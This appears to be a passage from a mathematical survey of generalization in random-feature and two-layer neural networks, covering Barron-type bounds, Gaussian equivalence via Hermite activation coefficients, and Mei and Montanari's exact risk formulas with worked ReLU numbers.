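A bound can far exceed the risk even for a simple linear target. The average of the coordinates, f*(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d, has C = 1. For inputs uniform on the cube, its variance is 1/(3d), or 0.0033 at d = 100, and this is the risk of predicting zero. Even without its constants, Barron's bound falls below 0.0033 only at about 170 million samples, whereas least squares recovers the function exactly from 100 noise-free samples. For a suitably rescaled version of this target, the bound of E and colleagues improves on a constant prediction only when n exceeds a multiple of d² log d. The factor d² comes from the target's variance, which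 is proportional to 1/d, rather than from the bound itself.

The bounds are loose for the average of the coordinates mainly because they must also hold for the hardest targets in the class, which require the square root. Klusowski and Barron cite lower bounds for networks of sinusoids with Gaussian noise. When the first-layer weights may be large enough, no estimator can have a worst-case squared risk below the order of √(d/n). When d is much larger than n, the limit is of order √((log d)/n).

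*The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Gu and Ding, 2020) bounds the expected absolute loss of networks whose absolute output weights sum to at most V. If the network has enough neurons and its first-layer weights may be large enough, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most the order of V√((d log n)/n) + τ/√n, and further neurons do not raise this bound. With continuously distributed noise, a small prediction error Δ typically raises the expected absolute loss by an amount proportional to Δ², not Δ, so the result is closer to Barron's squared risk of order √((d/n) log n) than to the d/n rate of linear regression. The paper appears to remove much of the gap between these rates because it compares its bound with the absolute prediction error of linear regression, which is of order √(d/n).

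Bounds that use the norm of the trained network can be looser still. E and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 neurons on two-class versions of the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the path norm divided by √n, which bounds the gap between test and training error up to logarithmic factors. Without a penalty, it was 58 on both full training sets, far too large to constrain the error. With a penalty, it fell to 0.27 on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10, but test accuracy barely changed, going from 98.8% to 97.8% on MNIST and from 84.5% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10.

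Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculate the gap exactly for a random-feature network. Many such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which controls the largest difference between test and training error over a whole class of networks. Yang and colleagues first take the class of all networks whose output weights have squared length at most a fixed multiple, for example 1.5, of the ridgeless fit's. They also consider the smaller class of those networks that fit every label exactly. They assume that the target is linear and that d, n and N grow in proportion.

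For very wide networks and a large number of samples per dimension, n/d, the three quantities scale as follows.

| Quantity | No label noise | With label noise, after subtracting τ² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound over the norm ball | (n/d)^(−1/2) | (n/d)^(1/2) |
| Uniform bound over exact fits in the ball | (n/d)^(−1) | constant |
| Error of the ridgeless fit | (n/d)^(−2) | (n/d)^(−1) |

With noisy labels, the risk falls like d/n, while the standard bound grows. If n/d rises from 10 to 1,000, these rates imply that the risk falls by a factor of 100 and the bound rises by a factor of 10. The bound grows because fitting noise exactly requires output weights whose squared length is proportional to n/d, so it has to cover a larger class of functions as the data grow. Restricting the class to exact fits stops the bound from growing but does not make it fall like d/n. Without noise, the risk and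 both bounds tend to zero, though at different rates.

The exponents come from straight-line fits to numerical values of the exact formulas, not from a separate proof. The formulas for the two uniform bounds also rely on assumptions about random matrices that Yang and colleagues expect to hold but do not prove. The formulas agreed with averages over 20 simulations with d = 200, n = 300 and N = 500.

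In their calculation, the exact uniform gap over a ball of squared radius A scales like A/√(n/d), as does a standard finite-sample bound based on Rademacher complexity. The standard bound is therefore about right for the worst network in the ball, but it is loose for ridgeless regression, which selects a much better network.

The bounds' dependence on width is more accurate. At fixed n/d, the risk and both uniform bounds approach their infinite-width values at the rate d/N, so the bounds correctly predict that very wide networks improve as they get wider.

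### What the bounds allow in the data

Exact formulas require detailed knowledge of the inputs. Yang and colleagues assume that the inputs are uniform on a sphere, that the target is linear and that the dimensions tend to infinity. Barron's theorem holds at every finite d, n and N for any input distribution on the cube. The coordinates may be strongly correlated or discrete, the inputs may lie on a curved surface of low dimension, and the target may be any function with finite C. The theorem also covers labels of zero and one, where f*(x) is the probability that the label is one. Klusowski and Barron allow unbounded noise if its large values are sufficiently rare, and Rahimi and Recht assume nothing about the joint distribution of inputs and labels except that samples are drawn independently from it.

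The bounds for fitted first layers allow general data, but they assume that training minimizes a constrained or penalized error over all the network's weights. No known efficient algorithm reliably finds this minimum. Klusowski and Barron add one neuron at a time, which replaces a search over about Nd weights with N searches over d weights. Each search is still non-convex, although it only has to come within a constant factor of the best neuron. If the first layer is frozen and the loss is convex, as in Rahimi and Recht's algorithm, the minimization is convex and can be solved efficiently.

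## What an activation function does to high-dimensional inputs

The exact risk formulas rest on a simplification that appears only in high dimension. When n and N are of order d, a nonlinear neuron has the same effect on the fit as a linear neuron with added noise:

σ(w·x) ≈ μ0 + μ1(w·x) + μ*z.

Here z has mean zero and variance one. Although z is a function of x, it behaves like noise that is independent across neurons and samples, so the activation affects the limiting risk only through a few numbers.

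### The three coefficients

For an input x on the sphere of radius √d and a weight vector w of length one, w·x has the same distribution as a single coordinate of x. Its density is proportional to (1 − u²/d)^((d−3)/2), which tends to the Gaussian e^(−u²/2) as d grows. Its fourth moment is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.94 at d = 100, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian variable G. Averages of σ(w·x) are therefore close to averages of σ(G).

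Hermite polynomials split σ into parts that are uncorrelated under this Gaussian distribution. The first four are 1, u, u² − 1 and u³ − 3u. Dividing the k-th polynomial by √(k!) gives it a mean square of one. With hₖ for the rescaled polynomials, the expansion is

σ(u) = Σₖ cₖhₖ(u), with cₖ = E[σ(G)hₖ(G)].

Since the parts are uncorrelated, E[σ(G)²] is the sum of the cₖ². The three activation coefficients are

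- μ0 = c₀ = E[σ(G)], the mean,
- μ1 = c₁ = E[Gσ(G)], the slope of the best linear approximation to σ,
- μ*, where μ*² = c₂² + c₃² + … = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1² is the variance that remains.

For ReLU, the mean is μ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Both E[Gσ(G)] and E[σ(G)²] equal E[G²1{G>0}], which is 1/2 by symmetry. Hence μ1 = 0.5 and μ*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091, so ζ² = μ1²/μ*² ≈ 2.75. The quadratic term contributes c₂² = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080, or 88% of μ*².

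A smooth example is the error function σ(u) = erf(u/√2) = 2Φ(u) − 1, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Because Φ(G) is uniform between 0 and 1, E[σ(G)²] is exactly 1/3. The mean is zero and the slope is 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so μ*² = 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015. This gives ζ² ≈ 21, which makes this activation much closer to linear than ReLU.

| Activation | μ0 | μ1 | μ*² | ζ² |
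|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 2.75 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 for negative inputs | 0.359 | 0.55 | 0.074 | 4.11 |
| erf(u/√2) | 0 | 0.564 | 0.015 | 21.2 |
| Linear, u | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Absolute value, \|u\| | 0.798 | 0 | 0.363 | 0 |

Mei and Montanari define ζ as μ1/μ* in their list of assumptions but as μ1²/μ*² in two of their theorems. Their risk formula is correct with the first definition, so the ζ² in that formula is the same as the ζ² in this table.

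### Why the remainder behaves like noise

Suppose U and V are standard Gaussian variables with correlation r. Then E[hⱼ(U)hₖ(V)] equals rᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. In high dimension, nearly all the relevant correlations are small, so their high powers are tiny.

If two neurons have weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ of length one, then wᵢ·x and wⱼ·x have correlation r = wᵢ·wⱼ over random Gaussian inputs. This correlation is typically about 1/√d. The linear parts of the two neurons have covariance μ1²r. Their remainders have covariance c₂²r² + c₃²r³ + …, which is of order 1/d. For ReLU at d = 1,000, typical values of these covariances are 0.008 and 0.00008. Each remainder still has its full variance μ*² and is uncorrelated with every linear function of x.

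Apart from the constant μ0, the N features therefore have a covariance matrix close to

μ1²WWᵀ + μ*²I,

where the rows of W are the weight vectors. Independent noise of variance μ*² in each neuron would produce the same matrix. Mei and Montanari prove that using this matrix in place of the exact one changes the risk by a negligible amount.

The remainder contains information about x, most of it quadratic for ReLU, but order d neurons and samples are too few to learn a general quadratic function. Whether the remainder can be treated as noise therefore depends on how n and N scale with d. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that treating it as noise can give the wrong test error when n and N are of order d².

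### The same effect in the kernel matrix

The kernel of an infinitely wide network shows the simplification from the side of the samples. With a Gaussian first layer and inputs of length √d, the rule for correlated Gaussians gives

K(x, x′) = c₀² + c₁²t + c₂²t² + …, with t = x·x′/d.

The squared Hermite coefficients of the activation are thus the power-series coefficients of the kernel. For ReLU, the series begins 0.159 + 0.25t + 0.080t².

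Two different training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so t is of order 1/√d. At d = 1,000 a typical t is 0.032, and the three terms are about 0.159, 0.008 and 0.00008. On the diagonal of the kernel matrix, however, an input meets itself and t = 1. No power of t is small there, and the entry is the full sum μ0² + μ1² + μ*², or 0.5 for ReLU. A straight line fitted to the off-diagonal entries would predict only 0.409. The kernel matrix is therefore close to

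μ0²11ᵀ + μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ*²I,

where 1 is the vector of ones and X is the n × d matrix of inputs.

A matrix with small entries can still have large eigenvalues, so the size of the entries alone doesn't justify dropping the quadratic term. The term's average, c₂²/d, matters, but only as a slight addition to the constant μ0². The fluctuations around this average have a small effect on the eigenvalues. For ReLU with d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, a Marchenko–Pastur estimate puts the nonzero eigenvalues of the linear part between 0.38 and 2.6, and those of the quadratic fluctuations within about 0.02 of zero.

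El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, proved a general theorem of this kind while studying nonlinear versions of principal component analysis. For kernels that depend on inner products or distances, the kernel matrix approaches a much simpler one when d and n grow in proportion. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) describes the simpler matrix as a first-order Taylor expansion. The largest error in any direction tends to zero, so each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix approaches the corresponding eigenvalue of the simpler one. El Karoui concludes that the problem becomes "essentially linear" and that heuristics from low dimension can be wildly wrong.

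Only the kernel's behaviour near t = 0 matters for the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix. Three continuous derivatives there are enough, according to *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (2012). The ReLU kernel meets this condition because averaging over random weights smooths out the kink in ReLU. The argument also assumes that the inputs have nearly equal length and are almost orthogonal to one another, which El Karoui warns may not be true of real data.

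The extra diagonal term μ*²I is the source of self-induced regularization. Kernel ridge regression inverts K + λI, so μ*² and λ simply add. At a fresh input, all kernel values are of the off-diagonal kind, and the prediction is close to a linear function b₀ + b·x. The intercept b₀ is almost free of any penalty when μ0 is not zero. The slope b minimizes

Σⱼ (yⱼ − b₀ − b·xⱼ)² + d·((μ*² + λ)/μ1²)·‖b‖².

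Even with λ = 0, a penalty of (d/ζ²)‖b‖² remains. For ReLU, this penalty is 0.36d‖b‖², which shrinks the coefficients by about 8% on average when there are five samples per dimension. For erf(u/√2), it is only 0.05d‖b‖².

An infinitely wide ridgeless network can therefore fit every noisy training label exactly and still act like a penalized linear regression on new inputs. This is possible because each training input has its own remainder, which can absorb what the linear part doesn't fit, and a new input has a different remainder. Mei and Montanari point out that at finite width N the off-diagonal kernel entries fluctuate by about 1/√N, which is not negligible, so treating μ*² as a plain ridge penalty is accurate only when N is much larger than d.

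### Gaussian equivalence

Gaussian equivalence makes the noise description precise. Keep the first-layer weights, the inputs and the labels, but replace each sample's feature vector by

μ0·1 + μ1Wx + μ*z,

where z now consists of N independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every sample. The claim is that training on these artificial features leads to the same limiting training error and the same limiting risk. Individual predictions may differ.

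Mei and Montanari state the equivalence for ridge regression with a linear target, and note that the proof is almost the same as for their main theorem. They also simulated the Gaussian model at d = 100 and n = 300, using the ReLU values of μ1 and μ*, and the risks matched the curve for the ReLU network. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, compared the two models directly at d = 200 and n = 600, averaging over 100 trials. Even at these sizes, the errors were very close, both for ReLU regression and for classification with tanh features and the logistic loss.

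The replacement turns a nonlinear problem into a linear one. If the target is linear, the labels and the artificial features are jointly Gaussian. Each label is then a linear function of the N features plus independent noise, as in ordinary least squares with N correlated inputs. When N is below n, the variance of least squares doesn't depend on these correlations, so the ridgeless variance should be

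τ²N/(n − N)

for every nonlinear activation. Ba and colleagues prove exactly this formula.

### A proof that swaps one sample at a time

A network's output is a sum over many neurons, so by a central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian when the output weights are chosen in advance. But training chooses the weights using the samples. Montanari and Saeed stress in *Universality of empirical risk minimization* that the fitted values at the training inputs are generally not Gaussian, even when the features are. A proof must therefore handle the dependence between the weights and the data.

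Hu and Lu do this by replacing the nonlinear feature vectors with Gaussian ones, one sample at a time. After n swaps, all the feature vectors are Gaussian. If each swap changes the minimum of the training objective, divided by N, by much less than 1/n on average, the total change is negligible.

1. Remove sample k and fit the output weights to the other n − 1 samples. These weights do not depend on sample k, so the central limit theorem applies to their prediction for it.
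2. Put sample k back. The minimum of the objective rises by an amount that depends on the leave-one-out prediction p, the label y and a number γ, which measures how easily the fit can bend towards the new sample. For the loss ½(p − y)², the rise is about (p − y)²/(2(1 + γ)).
3. Compare the rise for the nonlinear features with the rise for the Gaussian ones. In both cases γ concentrates around the same value. The prediction p and the label also have nearly the same joint distribution, because the two kinds of features have matching means and covariances.

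The average difference in step 3 is of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by N and adding up n swaps, with n proportional to N, gives a total of the same order. Step 1 also requires that no output weight is too large, since one dominant neuron would make the Gaussian approximation inaccurate, so Hu and Lu prove a bound on the largest weight.

The swaps show that the training errors are equal. For the test error, Hu and Lu add two small terms to the training objective, one proportional to the variance of the network's output and the other to the output's covariance with the direction that determines the label. Differentiating the objective's minimum value with respect to the size of each term gives the variance and the covariance, which together determine the test error.

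The argument relies on a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, which keep the fitted weights stable when one sample changes. Montanari and Saeed remove the convexity requirement. They mix the original features X with Gaussian features G as sin(t)X + cos(t)G and gradually change G into X by moving t from 0 to π/2. They control the change in the minimum along the way without tracking the minimizer. Their main condition is that weighted sums of the features are nearly Gaussian for all allowed weight vectors.

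One of Montanari and Saeed's counterexamples shows why the condition is needed. Let the features be independent random signs, and let the loss be zero whenever the prediction is exactly 1 or −1. A weight vector that selects a single feature then has zero loss on every sample. With Gaussian features and enough samples per feature, no weight vector of length one has a loss near zero. In random-feature networks, a similar problem could arise if the output layer put most of its weight on a few neurons. In a simulation with tanh features and a non-convex loss, Montanari and Saeed checked that the fitted weights stayed spread out, and the errors of the two models agreed closely.

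### Which activations the theorems allow

| Source | What it covers | Condition on the activation | Includes ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | risk of ridge regression | weakly differentiable; σ and its derivative grow at most exponentially; μ0, μ1 and μ* nonzero | yes |
| Ba and colleagues | variance of the ridgeless fit | Lipschitz, with finite Gaussian moments | yes |
| Hu and Lu | training and test error for smooth convex losses | odd, with bounded first, second and third derivatives | no |

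Mei and Montanari require the activation function to be weakly differentiable. Such a function may have kinks but no jumps, so ReLU is allowed and step functions are excluded. The derivative controls how much a feature changes when the inputs or weights move slightly, as they do when the proof replaces vectors on the sphere with Gaussian ones. The growth limit keeps averages such as E[σ(G)²] finite. μ* must be nonzero because the risk formula divides λ by μ*², and a nonzero μ1 keeps ζ away from zero.

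The condition that μ0 be nonzero is less natural. Mei and Montanari write that all commonly used activations satisfy their assumptions, but tanh violates this one because it is odd and therefore has μ0 = 0. The limiting risk doesn't depend on μ0, so the condition probably serves only to simplify the proof.

Ba and colleagues assume that the activation is Lipschitz, which limits random fluctuations in the features and helps averages over a large feature matrix converge to fixed values. A Lipschitz function grows at most linearly, so its Gaussian moments are finite. The condition excludes u² + u and eᵘ, which Mei and Montanari allow, but it doesn't require any coefficient to be nonzero. The theorem uses the constants Var σ(G) = μ1² + μ*² and μ1², which are equal only for a linear activation. It gives the variance for any target, but they prove only that the bias diverges at N = n for a linear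 target and is finite for N > n.

Hu and Lu use the activation's three bounded derivatives to control the error terms in their central limit theorem. They also require the activation to be odd. This makes μ0 zero and removes c₂, so the correlation between two remainders falls from order r² to order r³. ReLU has a kink and isn't odd, so it meets neither condition. Hu and Lu regard oddness as a limitation of the proof and expect the equivalence to hold for ReLU, as their simulation suggests. The equivalence theorem also assumes that the loss and penalty are smooth and that the penalty is strongly convex, so it doesn't directly cover ridgeless regression.

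The role of c₂ is clearest in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020). They prove that a few weighted sums of the features are jointly Gaussian with the quantities that determine the label. The theorem requires the activation σ to have three derivatives, with finite Gaussian averages of σ⁴ and of the squares of its first two derivatives. It also holds for Lipschitz activations, including ReLU, but convergence is then slower.

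If c₂ is not zero, however, the theorem puts a stricter condition on the weights in the sums. The squared length of a Gaussian input varies slightly from sample to sample. An activation with a quadratic part passes this variation to all neurons, and the shared variation can remain in the sum unless positive and negative weights nearly cancel. For ReLU and a random first layer, the error bound vanishes only if they do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the sum may still be Gaussian when the weights don't meet it. The theorem also takes the weights as given. Goldt and colleagues conjecture that it extends to trained weights and support this with simulations.

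Montanari and Saeed prove a general theorem about feature vectors, however they are produced, so it places no condition on an activation function. The theorem requires that projections of the features have tails no heavier than Gaussian and that the relevant weighted sums be nearly Gaussian. They verify these properties separately for random-feature networks.

### When a coefficient is zero

Leaky ReLU connects the two extreme cases. With slope s for negative inputs, it equals ((1 + s)/2)u + ((1 − s)/2)|u|. Setting s = 0 gives ReLU, s = 1 gives the linear activation and s = −1 gives the absolute value. For this family,

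ζ² = 2.75·((1 + s)/(1 − s))².

At s = 1 the activation is linear and μ* = 0. The kernel matrix is XXᵀ/d with no extra diagonal term, so there is no self-induced regularization. When n and N both exceed d, the ridgeless fit is the ordinary least-squares fit described earlier, with variance τ²d/(n − d).

A slight nonlinearity in the activation can greatly increase the variance of a ridgeless network. With d = 1,000, n = 5,000 and N = 4,000, the linear activation gives a variance of 0.25τ². At s = 0.99, μ*² is only about 0.000009, but the 4,000 features are no longer linear combinations of the 1,000 inputs. The fit therefore estimates 4,000 coefficients, and its limiting variance is τ²N/(n − N) = 4τ², sixteen times as large. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.001 brings the variance back to about 0.25τ², because it is large compared with μ*² and small compared with the linear part. The jump also disappears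 in very wide networks, where μ*² acts as a tiny ridge penalty on the linear fit.

At s = −1 the activation is even and μ1 = 0. The equivalent features are μ0 + μ*z, which do not depend on the input, so the fitted network's prediction for a fresh input is independent of β·x. The risk on a linear target is then F1² plus the mean square of the prediction, so the network cannot do better than predicting zero. Mei and Montanari's theorem excludes this case, but an intermediate step of their proof suggests the same conclusion, because the only term that lowers the risk when the fit agrees with the target contains a factor μ1.

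The equivalence establishes this failure for n and N of order d. For an exactly even activation, the failure persists for any number of samples and neurons. Every neuron has the same output at x and −x, so the whole network does too, whatever its output weights. A linear target changes sign between these two points, so the best even approximation to it is zero, and the risk cannot fall below F1².

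Adding a fixed offset inside each neuron breaks the symmetry of |u|. The shifted activation |u − 0.5| has μ1 ≈ −0.38 and ζ² ≈ 0.49, so a network with this activation can learn a linear target. But the self-induced penalty, about 2.1d‖b‖² in a very wide network, is still almost six times that of ReLU.

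## The exact risk of a wide random-feature network

Once the activation coefficients are known, the risk has an exact formula. Mei and Montanari prove in their Theorem 2 that when d, n and N grow in proportion, the risk of a random-feature network tends to

F1²·B + (τ² + F*²)·V + F*².

Here F1² and F*² are the variances of the target's linear and nonlinear parts, and τ² is the variance of the label noise. The numbers B and V depend only on n/d, N/d, ζ² = μ1²/μ*² and λ/μ*². For very wide networks, B and V have short formulas, and V is close to d/n when there are many samples per dimension.

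### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem makes six assumptions.

- The inputs are independent and uniform on the sphere of radius √d.
- The first-layer weight vectors are independent of the data and of each other, and uniform on the unit sphere.
- The activation satisfies the conditions given earlier: it has no jumps, it grows at most exponentially, and μ0, μ1 and μ* are all nonzero.
- The ratios N/d and n/d tend to fixed positive numbers.
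- The label noise is independent of the inputs, with mean zero, variance τ² and a finite fourth moment.
- The target is f*(x) = β₀ + β·x + g(x), where β₀ and β are fixed, ‖β‖² tends to F1², and g is a random nonlinear function.

The function g is a Gaussian process on the sphere, which means that its values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its mean is zero, and the covariance of g(x) and g(x′) depends only on the angle between x and x′. It has no constant or linear part, and its variance tends to F*². One example is a random quadratic function,

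g(x) = (F*/d)·(x·Gx − tr G),

where the d² entries of the matrix G are independent standard Gaussians. Setting g = 0 gives the linear target, for which β can be any vector of the right length.

The penalty λ must be positive and stay fixed as d grows. This section uses Mei and Montanari's scaling, in which λ corresponds to a penalty of (n/d)λ in the usual sum-of-squares form.

Under these assumptions, the absolute difference between the risk and the formula tends to zero when averaged over the inputs, the first layer, the label noise and g. The formula therefore approximates the risk of nearly every large network, not just the mean risk over many of them.

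The constant β₀ does not appear in the formula, because the network can fit it with almost no penalty.

### What the nonlinear part of the target costs

For a linear target, F1²·B is the bias and τ²·V is the variance. B is the share of the linear signal's variance that the fit gets wrong when the labels have no noise. V is the mean square of the function the network fits to pure noise of variance one.

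A nonlinear part in the target adds to the risk twice. The term F*² appears because the fitted network is close to a linear function on fresh inputs, so it captures none of g. No value of n/d, N/d or λ can lower the risk below F*². A very wide network approximates kernel ridge regression, but even that method cannot learn g from order d samples, since the random quadratic function above has order d² coefficients.

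The second contribution to the risk is F*²·V. Each training label contains the value g(xⱼ), which is uncorrelated with every linear function of xⱼ. The values at two different training inputs are also nearly uncorrelated. For the random quadratic function, their correlation is about 1/d, because it is the square of the normalized inner product x·x′/d. These values therefore affect a method that can estimate only linear coefficients in the same way as independent noise of variance F*². The same effect occurred in the earlier least-squares model, where the regression left out some of the relevant inputs.

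Unlike the label noise, g is the same function for every sample, so a repeated input would receive the same value again. Only τ²·V therefore counts as variance. The terms F*² and F*²·V remain when the label noise averages out, so they belong to the bias.

Mei and Montanari tested this prediction on three targets, using ReLU networks with d = 100 and n = 300. They averaged the results over 20 runs at each of many widths.

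| Target | F1² | F*² | τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noise and nonlinearity add up to 0.5 in every row. The three test errors were very close to each other and to the theoretical curve, both at λ = 10⁻⁸ and at λ = 10⁻³. These test errors have to include label noise to be comparable, because the risk, which excludes it, is 0.5 lower for the first target than for the other two. For a very wide network with λ near zero, the formula gives a test error of about 0.69, of which 0.50 comes from noise and nonlinearity combined, 0.16 from V and 0.03 from B.

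The second and third targets are simple. A linear regression with the single added feature x₁² could learn the second one exactly. The random-feature network cannot single out this feature because its first layer treats all directions alike, so its capacity is spread over all of the order d² quadratic functions.

These two targets also lie outside the theorem, which requires g to be random. Mei and Montanari interpret their simulations as evidence that the formula holds for any fixed nonlinear function, but do not prove this. For infinite width, Misiakiewicz and Montanari state that when n is proportional to d, the risk of kernel ridge regression has the same three terms for any fixed target with finite variance. Their theorem requires all the Hermite coefficients of the kernel to be positive, which excludes ReLU because its coefficients of odd degree 3 and above are zero. This condition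 seems stronger than necessary when n is of order d, because the formula then depends only on the linear coefficient and the sum of the higher ones.

### How the proof finds B and V

The proof first uses symmetry. Since neither the inputs nor the weights prefer a direction, β may as well point in a random direction. The proof then replaces the covariance matrix of the features by μ1²WWᵀ + μ*²I, the approximation from the previous section, where the rows of W are the first-layer weight vectors. After these steps the risk is close to

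F1²(1 − 2Ψ₁ + Ψ₂) + (τ² + F*²)Ψ₃ + F*².

Ψ₁ is the covariance between a linear target of variance one and the function fitted to it. Ψ₂ is the mean square of that fitted function, and Ψ₃ is the mean square of a function fitted to noise of variance one. Thus B is the limit of 1 − 2Ψ₁ + Ψ₂, and V is the limit of Ψ₃.

Each Ψ is the trace of a product of random matrices. To compute all three at once, Mei and Montanari build a symmetric matrix with N + n rows whose off-diagonal blocks are the feature matrix and its transpose. The diagonal blocks contain adjustable multiples of the identity, of WWᵀ and of XXᵀ. Differentiating the matrix's log-determinant with respect to their coefficients gives the three traces.

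The determinant itself follows from the matrix's eigenvalues. The proof removes one row and column, computes how the rest of the matrix responds, and obtains two equations for two unknowns ν₁ and ν₂:

ν₁ = (N/d) / (−ξ − ν₂ − ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)),

ν₂ = (n/d) / (−ξ − ν₁ − ζ²ν₁/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)),

with ξ = i√((N/d)(n/d)λ/μ*²). Exchanging N and n exchanges the two equations, which reflects the fact that weights and inputs play the same part in σ(w·x). B and V are ratios of polynomials in the product ν₁ν₂, ζ², N/d and n/d. They are long expressions, but easy to evaluate on a computer.

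### A wide network is ridge regression on the raw inputs

The expressions simplify when N is much larger than both n and d. Mei and Montanari obtain this case, their Theorem 4, by first letting d, n and N grow in proportion and then letting N/d go to infinity. The previous section leads to the same answer by a more direct route. It showed that a very wide network predicts with a nearly linear function b₀ + b·x, whose slope b minimizes a penalized sum of squares. In the present scaling of λ, that sum is

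Σⱼ (yⱼ − b₀ − b·xⱼ)² + dκ‖b‖², with κ = (1 + (n/d)λ/μ*²)/ζ².

The 1 in the numerator is the self-induced regularization, and the other term comes from the explicit penalty. At λ = 0 the network still behaves like ridge regression with κ = 1/ζ².

What remains is the risk of ridge regression on d uncorrelated inputs. If the sample covariance matrix were exactly the identity, ridge regression would multiply each least-squares coefficient by n/(n + dκ). With random inputs, the factor s is smaller and solves

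s = (n − ds)/(n − ds + dκ).

The fit itself uses up ds of the n samples' degrees of freedom, and only the remaining n − ds count against the penalty. This is a quadratic equation, and its solution between 0 and 1 is

s = ½[1 + κ + n/d − √((1 + κ + n/d)² − 4n/d)].

Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the risk through a simpler problem with the same limiting risk. In that problem, one observes each coefficient of β directly, with independent noise of variance ω²/n, and multiplies the observation by s. The noise level ω² is larger than the variance of the label noise because errors in the other d − 1 coefficients also affect the estimate of any one coefficient. It is given by ω² = L + τ² + F*², where L is the mean squared error in the linear part of the prediction.

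The error of the simpler problem has two parts. Shrinking the coefficients loses (1 − s)²F1² of the signal, and the noise contributes s²ω²/n for each of d coefficients. Hence

L = (1 − s)²F1² + s²(d/n)(L + τ² + F*²).

Solving for L gives L = F1²·B + (τ² + F*²)·V, with

B = (1 − s)² / (1 − s²d/n),

V = (s²d/n) / (1 − s²d/n).

Adding the missed nonlinear part F*² gives the full risk. These are the formulas of Mei and Montanari's Theorem 4 in different notation. The auxiliary variable in that theorem equals −s/(1 − s), which is also the limit of ζ²ν₁ν₂ as N/d grows. When κ tends to zero with n > d, the formulas give s = 1, B = 0 and V = d/(n − d), which matches the least-squares result.

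"Wide" here means that N is larger than any fixed multiple of d as d goes to infinity, not that N goes to infinity while d stays fixed. λ = 0 means the limit as λ goes to zero, taken after d goes to infinity. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the exact minimum-norm fit to the labels has the same limiting risk, but their theorem covers only fits with a very small positive penalty.

### Where the d/n rate comes from

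Suppose that λ = 0 and that there are many samples per dimension. The equation for s then gives 1 − s ≈ κd/n, so the fit shrinks the coefficients by a proportion that vanishes like d/n. Substituting this into B and V gives, to leading order,

V ≈ d/n and B ≈ κ²(d/n)² = (d/n)²/ζ⁴.

The risk of a wide ridgeless network is therefore approximately

F*² + (τ² + F*²)·d/n + F1²·(d/n)²/ζ⁴.

The middle term is the d/n law. It arises as in linear regression, because the network estimates d linear coefficients and each adds to the risk 1/n times the variance of whatever acts as noise. The activation does not affect this term, but it affects the bias through ζ. The bias is of order (d/n)² because it depends on the square of the proportion lost to shrinkage, which is of order d/n.

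If the labels are noise-free and the target is linear, the d/n term disappears and the risk falls like (d/n)². This explains the exponents that Yang and colleagues found numerically for the ridgeless fit, which were 2 without label noise and 1 with it. If the labels are noise-free but the target has a nonlinear part, the d/n term remains and the risk approaches F*² instead of zero.

When noise is present but weak, the (d/n)² term can dominate at smaller n/d. The two terms are equal when n/d = ρ/ζ⁴, where ρ = F1²/(τ² + F*²) is the signal-to-noise ratio. For ReLU, ζ⁴ is about 7.6. At ρ = 2, the d/n term is larger throughout the range where the approximation is useful. But at ρ = 1,000, the terms are equal at about 130 samples per dimension, and with fewer samples the risk falls roughly fourfold for each doubling of the data.

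A fixed positive λ changes the limit. Since κ contains the term (n/d)λ/μ1², the penalty on b then grows in proportion to the data, and s no longer tends to 1. As n/d grows, V still vanishes but B tends to

(λ/(λ + μ1²))².

For ReLU and λ = 0.1, the remaining bias is 0.082 of the linear signal's variance, so the network fails to recover about 8% of it however large n/d is. With F1² = 1, a linear target and τ² = 0.5, the risk falls only from 0.131 at n/d = 10 to 0.086 at n/d = 100, compared with a fall from 0.053 to 0.005 without the penalty. At λ = 0.001, the remaining bias is only 0.00002.

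This effect depends on how the loss is written. If the loss sums the squared errors, a penalty with a fixed coefficient leaves κ fixed as the data grow, and the bias still vanishes like (d/n)². In Mei and Montanari's scaling, a small λ adds about λ/μ1² to the lost proportion 1 − s, and therefore about F1²(λ/μ1²)² to the risk. With noise or nonlinearity, the d/n term therefore still dominates as long as λ² is much smaller than d/n. But for the bias to stay at order (d/n)², λ must shrink at least in proportion to d/n.

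### Worked numbers for ReLU

For ReLU, 1/ζ² is 0.363. If the target is linear with F1² = 1 and the noise variance is τ² = 0.5, then ρ = 2 and predicting zero has risk 1. With n/d = 2 and λ = 0, the equation for s becomes s² − 3.363s + 2 = 0, which gives s = 0.772. Then B = 0.074 and V = 0.424, so the risk is 0.074 + 0.5 × 0.424 = 0.286.

| Samples per dimension, n/d | s | B | V | Risk of the wide network, λ = 0 | Risk of least squares on the inputs |
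|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.578 | 0.268 | 0.712 | 1 (minimum norm) |
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.289 | 0.438 | 0.508 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.074 | 0.424 | 0.286 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.961 | 0.0016 | 0.102 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
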